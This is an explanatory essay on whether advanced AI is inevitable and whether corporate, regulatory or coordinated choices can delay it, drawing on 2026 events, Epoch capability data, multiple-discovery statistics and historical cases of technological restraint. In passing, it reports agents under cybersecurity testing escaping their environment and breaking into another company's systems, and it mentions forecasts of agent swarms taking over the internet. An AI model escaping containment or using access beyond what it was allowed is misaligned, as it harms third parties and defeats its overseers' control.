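# Is advanced AI inevitable, and can corporate hubris or understaffing slow it?

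## What the claim of inevitability says, and what would count as slowing AI

The claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is inevitable means that somebody will build it whatever any person, company or government chooses. "Advanced" has no settled meaning, but most people who argue about the claim mean something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Developers, investors and politicians have made the inevitability claim for years, and the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, have defended it in an essay.

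The claim became a practical question in autumn 2026. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. The frontier is the best capability that any developer's system has reached at a given date. Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. President Donald Trump replied two days later that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

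Neither side behaved as though the pace of AI were beyond anyone's control. In the post that gave Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* its headline, Trump pleaded for the industry not to be killed, which makes sense only if somebody could kill it. AP reported that share prices slipped that Monday on the prospect of a slower build-out, so investors thought a slowdown was at least conceivable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to claiming inevitability when he told reporters "We can't pause", but his reason was that China would not pause either, which is a forecast of another government's choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) rejected the claim outright: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argued that technologies develop where there is money, and that regulation changes where the money is.

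### Four claims under one word

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that it is possible, that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that nobody's choice affects when or how it arrives. Only the last is strictly a claim of inevitability, and it can be false even if the other three are true.

The fact that something is possible doesn't mean people will do it. The 1969 Moon landing showed that people could get there, but after the last astronauts left in December 1972, no government paid for another crewed landing for the next half-century.

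Even when a technology does eventually arrive, people can have some choice about when. Self-driving cars reached the road after more than two decades of development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare those decades with the few hours in which AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess. Both used the same loop, in which a better system gathers better data and the data improve the system. But the car developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. A society that tolerated more crashes might well have had the cars sooner.

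Amodei himself makes the case for "soon". He wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that on 30 November he nonetheless postponed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) of Anthropic's next model from November to January. He thinks the danger is close, but he still expects a company's decision to affect the timing.

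Amodei's writings through the year are consistent if he believes that advanced AI is coming but that its date can move. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". In November he still held that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay he asked for a slower pace. Consistency doesn't make him right, and Karpf points out that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while heading the company currently winning the race.

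Much of the evidence offered for inevitability, such as steeply rising test scores, bears on whether advanced AI will arrive soon, not on whether people's choices can change the date. Taken literally, the claim that they can't is too easy to refute, since a single decision that moved the date by a day would disprove it. The question worth arguing about is whether any choice that real companies and governments might make would shift the date by enough to matter.

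### Technological determinism

The claim that AI is inevitable draws on technological determinism, the older view that technology largely determines how society changes. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, divides this view into two assumptions: that technology develops by its own laws, with little room for human choice, and that its effects on society are fixed. He finds it in stock phrases about genies that can't be put back in the bottle. Optimists and pessimists share the view but disagree about whether technology leads to progress or ruin.

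The inevitability claim assumes only that nothing will stop the development of advanced AI. Someone can accept this and still think that laws and institutions will determine how it affects wages or elections.

Van de Poel writes that most professional philosophers of technology have moved from determinism to the view that people shape technologies according to their interests and values. He sees most promise in a third view, that technology and society shape each other and some technical developments are very hard to redirect. On this view, the difficulty is at least partly social, and comes from organisations, sunk investment and the distribution of power. An observer who sees a technology advance despite all objections may therefore mistake the effects of contracts and rivalries for a law of technology. Contracts and rivalries can also be extremely hard to change, but if we call the outcome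 inevitable, we stop asking what it would take to change them.

Van de Poel also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still steer a technology but don't know enough about its effects to steer it well, and by the time they do, it is entrenched. Amodei's change of mind follows this pattern fairly closely. Business Standard reports that he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a slowdown because models then were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. By 2026 current systems gave him plenty of evidence, but his company was also on its way to a stock-market listing that raised $81 billion.

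### Invention and diffusion

In many disputes about the speed of AI, people are talking about different processes. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use them, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads.

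Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technology takes decades to spread even when it is invented quickly. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in fields including criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still run on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, largely for safety reasons.

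All of this could be true even while frontier AI advanced rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, because they expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in cybersecurity evaluations got out of their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This gives some reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the risks, because the harm occurred during testing and didn't depend on anyone adopting the agents.

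In these terms, slowing AI therefore means slowing invention. A government that keeps AI out of hospitals slows adoption but does not slow the development of more advanced systems.

### Delay, and two ways to lose time without choosing to

Delay means how much later the frontier reaches a given level than it would otherwise have done. For a level of capability L:

delay at L = (date on which the frontier reaches L) − (date on which it would otherwise have reached L)

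If no developer ever reaches L, the technology has stopped. If a rival reaches L on the day the leader would have, there is no delay, but a different company has built the system, possibly with much more or much less care. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that where several developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, because a system's danger depends on its safeguards, the care taken in training it, and its makers' willingness to hold it back.

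Anthropic's postponement shows why a company's pause and the delay to the frontier need separate names. The company put off pretraining by at least six weeks. Its own delay is probably shorter, because smaller experiments continued in the meantime and make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. The delay to the frontier may be even shorter, or zero, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account.

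A company can also slow down without meaning to. Hubris is overconfidence that leads managers to override warnings or misjudge a project. A failed bet counts as hubris only if managers dismissed a warning or misjudged the project because of overconfidence, not bad luck. Understaffing is a shortage of qualified people for a team's assigned work. A company can hire thousands and still leave one team short, so total headcount is a poor measure of understaffing. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work during its postponement, with more than a hundred others to follow. Such a transfer eases a shortage in one part of the company but may create one in another, so it is not obvious in advance whether understaffing will slow a developer down or let it hurry.

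### A yardstick for delay

Measuring a delay requires a scale for the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At its launch the index drew on nearly forty benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because Epoch also estimates how difficult each benchmark is, it can compare models that were not tested on the same ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. The figures below come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, and each model had the top score at its release.

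| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | none given |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | none given |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

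The frontier has moved at a fairly steady rate for about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the rate at roughly 15 points a year from April 2024, up from 8 before. It cautioned that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September edition gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One point is worth about three and a half weeks of progress at 15 points a year and about three weeks and five days at 14, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

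Amodei has said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By this conversion, two years equals 30 points, nearly the whole increase from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, and six weeks equals 1.7 points. If Anthropic had never released Claude Fable 5, the best score in June 2026 would have been GPT-5.5 Pro's, which was 0.8 points lower, or less than three weeks of progress.

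The index is too imprecise to measure differences that small. The 90 per cent interval around Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, which is about five months of progress, so one cannot be sure that the model was ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores also change when Epoch AI re-estimates them. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, and the September edition gives it 153.06, a drop equivalent to three weeks of progress even though the model had not changed.

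The best score also rises in jumps as new models come out, while the trend is a straight line. By 13 August 2026 the line had reached 164.5, and the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. That gap is weak evidence of a seven-week delay, because it was well inside Epoch's prediction interval for the next leading model, and three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

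A harder problem is that nobody can observe when the frontier would otherwise have reached a given level. The obvious substitute is to extend the past trend, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, calls such a projection naive. If the underlying pace of development is increasing, a frontier that stays exactly on the old trend line has been delayed. There are signs that the pace is increasing. In November, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) and other outlets reported. METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI itself.

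The index also leaves out models that developers haven't released. In September OpenAI said that an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, so the frontier was already ahead of any model on public sale. In late November the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had since suggested another measure for pacing, perplexity in pretraining, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer can measure it long before a release. Neither the index nor perplexity shows much about how useful a model is. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, a result that revealed little about whether it could practise law.

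The index is good enough to measure a delay of about a year, since 15 missing points would be hard to overlook. It is close to useless for a delay of six weeks, where the evidence has to come from what particular companies did and when.

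## The case that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize published *The future of AI is already written*, an unusually direct defence of the inevitability claim (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor, which represents AI that can do virtually any job without human help. They don't think people can stop at tools that merely assist workers.

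Their argument has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon invents the next.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other converge on the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. No society can permanently forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming economic or military advantage.
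4. AI that can replace human workers gives such an advantage.

Proponents conclude that somebody will build advanced AI whatever others decide. The premises about advantage would be enough on their own to support that conclusion. The premises about prerequisites and convergence support a broader claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose.

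Barnett and colleagues argue only that nobody can stop advanced AI for good. They concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A reader could therefore accept all four premises and still think it worth fighting for two more years of preparation.

### The evidence from multiple discovery

Multiple discovery is when two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues use it to show that inventions follow their prerequisites. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

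Scholars have collected such cases for more than a century. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published their collection in "Are inventions inevitable?" in 1922, and Robert Merton, another sociologist, later assembled 264 cases. Merton (1963) remarked that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the pattern, so the idea of multiple discovery has itself been reached independently many times.

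The technology writer Kevin Kelly added survey evidence in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether other researchers had ever beaten them to a result. Forty-six per cent said it had happened once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because they count scientists rather than discoveries. Suppose a scientist produces twenty results in a career, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of being found first by somebody else. That scientist has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to at least one result. Hagstrom's survey is therefore compatible with scientists being first to about 95 per cent of their results.

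Kelly also reports a study by the economist Adam Jaffe of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45 per cent of cases, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent within a year. If the winner of one of those disputes had given up, the world would probably have waited less than a year for the loser's version. But people only fight over priority when they finish close together, so the study doesn't measure how often an inventor has a rival half a year behind.

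Merton argued that few multiples are known because researchers drop a line of work when they see others publishing on it, so many potential multiples leave no trace. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard admitting that he did this. No doubt it happens often, but Merton went much further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle potential multiples. In a passage reprinted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), he called this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". That is a weakness, because if every discovery with one discoverer counts as a forestalled multiple, no historical record could contradict the hypothesis.

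### What the numbers imply about discoveries nobody makes

Kelly's strongest statistical evidence comes from the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled several lists of multiples and counted how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts resembled a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur when they happen independently and at random. Kelly took this as a sign that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

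The model works as follows. Many people search among many possible discoveries, and over some period each possible discovery attracts μ independent discoverers on average. The probability that a particular one attracts exactly k discoverers is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Setting k to zero gives e^(−μ), the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes.

| Average discoverers per possible discovery (μ) | Nobody makes it | One discoverer | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
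|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, 42 per cent of the discoveries that people make are multiples, and people still miss 37 per cent of what they could have discovered. Frequent multiples therefore show that inventors are often replaceable, but they don't show that each invention was certain. For people to miss only 5 per cent, the average would have to be three, and then more than four in five discoveries would be multiples.

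The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, and later Simonton, fitted this model to the historical lists and got averages of about one. But a list of multiples leaves out every discovery with a single discoverer and every discovery that nobody made, so researchers have to infer the missing share from the proportions among the rest. At an average of one, for instance, there should be three discoveries with two discoverers for every one with three. That inference works only if the distribution is Poisson.

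The number of discoverers per discovery probably doesn't follow the Poisson model. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined Merton's cases, 1,434 of Simonton's, 880 from an archive of protein structures and 624 that they identified among scientific papers published since 1900. All four datasets had more discoveries with many discoverers than the model allows. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

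A long tail makes that conclusion harder to defend, because researchers who crowd onto some problems leave others alone. Suppose half of possible discoveries have no discoverer, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. The average is still one discoverer per possible discovery. Half of the discoveries that people make are now multiples, up from 42 per cent, but people also miss half of all possible discoveries, up from 37 per cent.

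The dataset of papers may also misidentify multiples. Li and colleagues treat papers as multiples when each displaces the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. They measure this with the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of that scale to the other, and that the index can hide simultaneous discoveries when one paper cites the other. The dataset may therefore omit real multiples. It may also include false ones, since two papers can supersede the same predecessor without making the same discovery.

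### AI as a crowded field

Several well-funded companies are pursuing advanced AI at once, so the average number of successes to assume in the Poisson model is closer to five than to one. With an average of five, the model gives less than a 1 per cent chance that nobody succeeds. This is probably the best argument for inevitability based on multiple discovery.

The calculation assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, but they depend on many of the same chip suppliers and investors, and the same law could bind most of them. A shock that stops one might stop them all, in which case five developers offer little more assurance than one. Multiple discovery is good evidence that AI development would continue after the loss of a single company, but much weaker evidence that it would continue after something that hit every company at once.

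The crowd is also there because people chose to pay for it. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, makes this point in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. He recalls that Google published the research paper behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. His evidence is how much experts' forecasts have shortened since 2020, but forecasts can shorten for many reasons, so that figure is hard to credit. Still, it would be odd if the choices had made no difference.

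Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4 as an example of how quickly inventions follow their prerequisites, in this case compute, the amount of computation developers use to train, test or run AI. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology, but it matters in this dispute because it is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain before models reach critical levels.

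Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that he thinks an AI breakthrough becomes likely within a window of time once its prerequisites are in place. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before compute was cheap enough for those ideas to have much effect. Once any doctoral student can afford to experiment, a breakthrough is unlikely to take much longer. The cost of compute indicates fairly well when such a window opens, but nobody has said how many years it lasts.

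Even a finding that many people make independently may never be put into practice. Kelly describes six teams of physicists who each derived the formula for sustaining a nuclear chain reaction while working in wartime secrecy. Four treated it as mere theory, while two built it into their experiments, and one of those produced a bomb. Kelly concludes that the general idea was inevitable but its particular expression wasn't, and that the difference could matter a great deal. Similarly, a doctoral student can rediscover an AI training method, but training a frontier model requires an organisation willing to spend enormous sums.

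### Wheels without carts

The evidence that separate societies converge comes mainly from the Americas. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features common to both societies, including irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They acknowledge differences in language, customs and religion but name no technology that only one of the societies had, so their list doesn't show whether the two were technologically similar overall or only in the examples chosen.

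Drago's counterexample is the Aztecs, who had wheels on children's toys but no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push a handcart, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya built raised roads, one running more than sixty miles in a nearly straight line, but had no wheeled vehicles to use on them. Drago adds that in the second century BC the Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and that nobody made anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD.

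A defender of convergence can reply that the peoples of Mexico did invent the wheel. They didn't adopt it for transport, but this put none of them at a disadvantage because no neighbour had carts either. This is a good reply, but it concedes that a useful technology can sit idle for centuries as long as no rival uses it. If so, rivalry, rather than the logic of invention, forces a society to adopt a technology.

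Convergence is also far too slow to settle a dispute about AI. In 1519 Spain had ships that could cross an ocean and the Aztecs did not. If two societies can count as converging while one is centuries behind the other, then a century without advanced AI would also be consistent with convergence. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by someone who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, answers Mechanize's water metaphor by pointing out that much of the world's water is not at the lowest point it could reach. Some is in lakes and clouds, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

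### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on dates. In *The Future of Humanity*, he conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture.

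He reasons that neglect rarely lasts forever. Even if nobody funds the direct route to some capability, general progress in instruments and understanding continues until another route opens up or the neglected one becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

In the Poisson model, which gives only a rough picture, the average number of discoverers grows with time. If a possible discovery attracts one discoverer per generation on average, the chance that nobody has made it is 37 per cent after one generation, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. Almost every possible discovery is therefore made eventually, provided that people keep looking.

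That proviso is the condition in Bostrom's conjecture, and it is a demanding one, since war or collapse could end research. He identifies two ways the conjecture could be false even if research continues. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that is feasible. Supporters of a permanent ban on advanced AI are hoping for the second outcome. Under the Poisson model, a ban would have to keep the rate of attempts at or very near zero in every generation, even as better tools made each attempt easier.

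Bostrom allows that people's choices can still matter in the meantime. He says that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities forward, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Somebody could accept the whole conjecture and still not expect advanced AI until the twenty-fourth century, so it doesn't support the claim that AI is coming soon and that resistance is pointless.

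### Competition as the force behind inevitability

Dafoe offers a reason why societies might lose the choice much sooner. Historians who rejected determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". In his account, first published in 2015, one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage. Other groups can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they must adopt it too or lose resources to the first group.

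This explains why scholars of technology keep disagreeing. Those who study how engineers and managers made a particular decision see people choosing between real alternatives, while those who study centuries see steady trends that no one seems to have chosen. On Dafoe's account both are right, because competition lets people choose freely in the short run but removes the losers in the long run. Competition can have this effect without any fighting, since leaders who foresee a threat will adopt the technology in advance. His clearest example is Japan, which largely gave up firearms for some two hundred years until American steamships arrived in 1853.

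Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They hold that governments promote new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, and that stronger competition among states therefore speeds adoption. Most countries adopt technology that others invented, so their argument bears more on how fast AI will spread than on whether anyone will create it.

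The pressure also varies in strength. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although he notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is one such warning.

Drago's main complaint is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim of inevitability whenever somebody tests it. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but when discussing nuclear power and human cloning, they restrict the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. Drago calls the result unfalsifiable because the only test of whether a technology's advantages are decisive is whether people develop it.

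Barnett and colleagues could answer that they can narrow their claim to decisive technologies because they only need it to hold for AI. Drago's charge does succeed against anyone who judges a technology's advantage only after seeing the outcome. AI is less open to this objection than most technologies, because investors and governments already act as though its advantage were decisive. If humanity still went without it for a long time, that would count against the claim.

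It is unclear how long, however. Barnett and colleagues set human cloning aside partly because it has been feasible for only about one generation, which they consider too short a test. By that rule, a generation without advanced AI wouldn't refute their claim either. But nearly everyone who wants to slow AI would regard a generation's delay as an extraordinary success, so a claim that allows for such a delay is irrelevant to what people are arguing about.

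Another objection is that the argument from competition treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. That ability is poor at present, and rival companies and states do push each other along, but it has changed before and could change again. A civilisation that could make decisions as a whole could choose among technologies. Competitive pressure also requires more than one competitor free to act. If everyone capable of building advanced AI made an agreement that each could check, nobody could gain by secretly breaking it, and the pressure would largely disappear. Dafoe accepts much of this on 80,000 Hours, saying that with global coordination humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe, even if researchers had only partly solved the problem of making it behave as intended.

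The best reply is that coordination would have to start before the technology arrives, include every capable state, and last. As compute gets cheaper, more parties become capable and the agreement gets harder to keep. Permanent abstention therefore looks unlikely. The argument is weaker against a temporary agreement among the few developers now at the frontier, which would need to hold for only a few years to cause a meaningful delay.

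### Would a slowdown be worth having?

The remaining premise is that AI offers an advantage nobody can forgo. Barnett and colleagues reason that a machine could in principle do any task, so AI can raise productivity in almost every field. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in each room. They conclude that any nation that abstains from AI will quickly fall far behind.

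How quickly the benefits of AI arrive matters here. Barnett and colleagues say that cloning is not a real test of their claim because its benefits would take many decades to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic benefits of AI to take decades as well. If they are right, a country that held back would fall behind slowly and could change its mind. But developers and governments act on the advantage they expect, and they are now spending as though it were near. That can drive a race even if they turn out to be wrong.

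In a November 2026 essay for his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. In such an explosion, AI would improve itself faster and faster once it passed some threshold. Slowing progress by half would delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe people could organise one. The novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, when he wrote that laws against such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first.

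Smith's examples follow from the fact that halving the rate of progress doubles the time remaining. A threshold two years away is delayed by two years, and one five years away by five. These delays are large by the definition of delay that matters here, and they match or exceed the extra year or two that Amodei has asked for.

Amodei wants the extra time so that alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, can catch up. Smith thinks the time would be of little use, because in an explosion progress would immediately outrun any human research and the AI would end up deciding on its own alignment. He may be right, but his prediction is about what people could accomplish with the time, and it gives no reason to think they couldn't get it. Smith even says that he is more optimistic than Vinge and that sufficiently frightened people could engineer a slowdown, so he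 agrees with those he is criticising that the date can move.

Vinge's warning that somebody else will build advanced AI also depends on who that somebody is. A law that binds one company leaves its rivals free to continue, and they may be only months behind. If a law bound all the leading developers, the remaining groups might have fewer chips and less experience. They might still build it, but it would probably take them longer.

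### The claim that survives

A weaker claim holds up fairly well. Somebody will probably build advanced AI if it is possible, as long as research continues, several capable developers expect a large advantage from it, and no agreement or law binds them all. The evidence doesn't support anything stronger than "probably", because multiple discovery is common but far from universal, and the arguments from competition depend on competitors being unable to make binding agreements with one another.

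Each of those conditions depends partly on what people decide. The claim is also consistent with a delay of several years, or even decades unless one also assumes that the advantages of AI will come quickly.

Even if advanced AI is inevitable, how people get there may matter as much as whether they do. *Water Above the Ocean* compares this to the end of British rule. Britain was too small to govern a far-flung empire forever, so Canada and India were both going to become independent. Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

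If only one company refuses to build advanced AI, its rivals will probably carry on, and its refusal may change little except who builds it first. This reasoning doesn't show that advanced AI would still be built if all the companies stopped together.

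## The historical record of valuable technologies refused or delayed

Competition can push people into building a technology they would rather do without, but Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people have resisted far more often than most of her colleagues in AI safety assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

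Grace also suspects that people are pessimistic because they tend to assume that if nobody can stall AI forever, nobody can stall it at all, and that any economic incentive to build it must be irresistible. She guesses instead that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

Her evidence for this includes penicillin, which hardly anyone opposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a medicine until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. Restraint means deciding not to develop or use a technology that its maker could have profited from. Nobody decided against penicillin, so it isn't an example of restraint, but it does show that people can fail to pursue an enormous benefit for eleven years. AI is unlikely to suffer the same neglect, given how much money people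 are already putting into it.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected many more cases. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts them by cause. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years before 1733, apparently because no one thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee blocked an early version of the internet, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

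Several of these cases have little to do with restraint. The weavers overlooked an invention, and the sawmill investors misread the law. A better test is whether people have knowingly given up something valuable, and what they lost by doing so.

### What three refusals cost

AI Impacts tried to quantify this in studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which its researcher Jeffrey Heninger published in March 2023. In each case, someone stood to gain a lot from the technology, but concern about harm to other people hindered it.

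Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) covers one version, in which aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Spraying would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and by mid-century it could benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. No country has tried it. Until 2006, scientists observed a taboo against even writing about the idea, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than fifty a year.

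Between 2010 and 2023, researchers twice planned outdoor tests of stratospheric spraying, and neither test went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments rarely fund research on it, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. A city council shut down even a much smaller project, a test of a machine that sprays sea-salt mist to cool the area around it, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the restraint on geoengineering from 1974, when scientists proposed the idea.

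The temptation is smaller than the trillions suggest, however. A large country acting alone would gain something like $10 billion a year after costs, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less.

France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. According to the second study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a later Italian government that favoured nuclear power estimated that this decision cost more than €50 billion. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected that government's plan to build new reactors.

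Germany started no new reactors after 1982, decided to close its existing ones after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and planned to shut the last of them in April 2023. Closing about half of them added roughly $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The reductions in nuclear waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

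The United States made nuclear power more expensive to build without ever deciding to give it up. Its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would directly save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths each year. The savings figure assumes that, under different rules, nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Experts dispute the costs of nuclear power, so the estimate of deaths prevented is more reliable than the estimate of savings.

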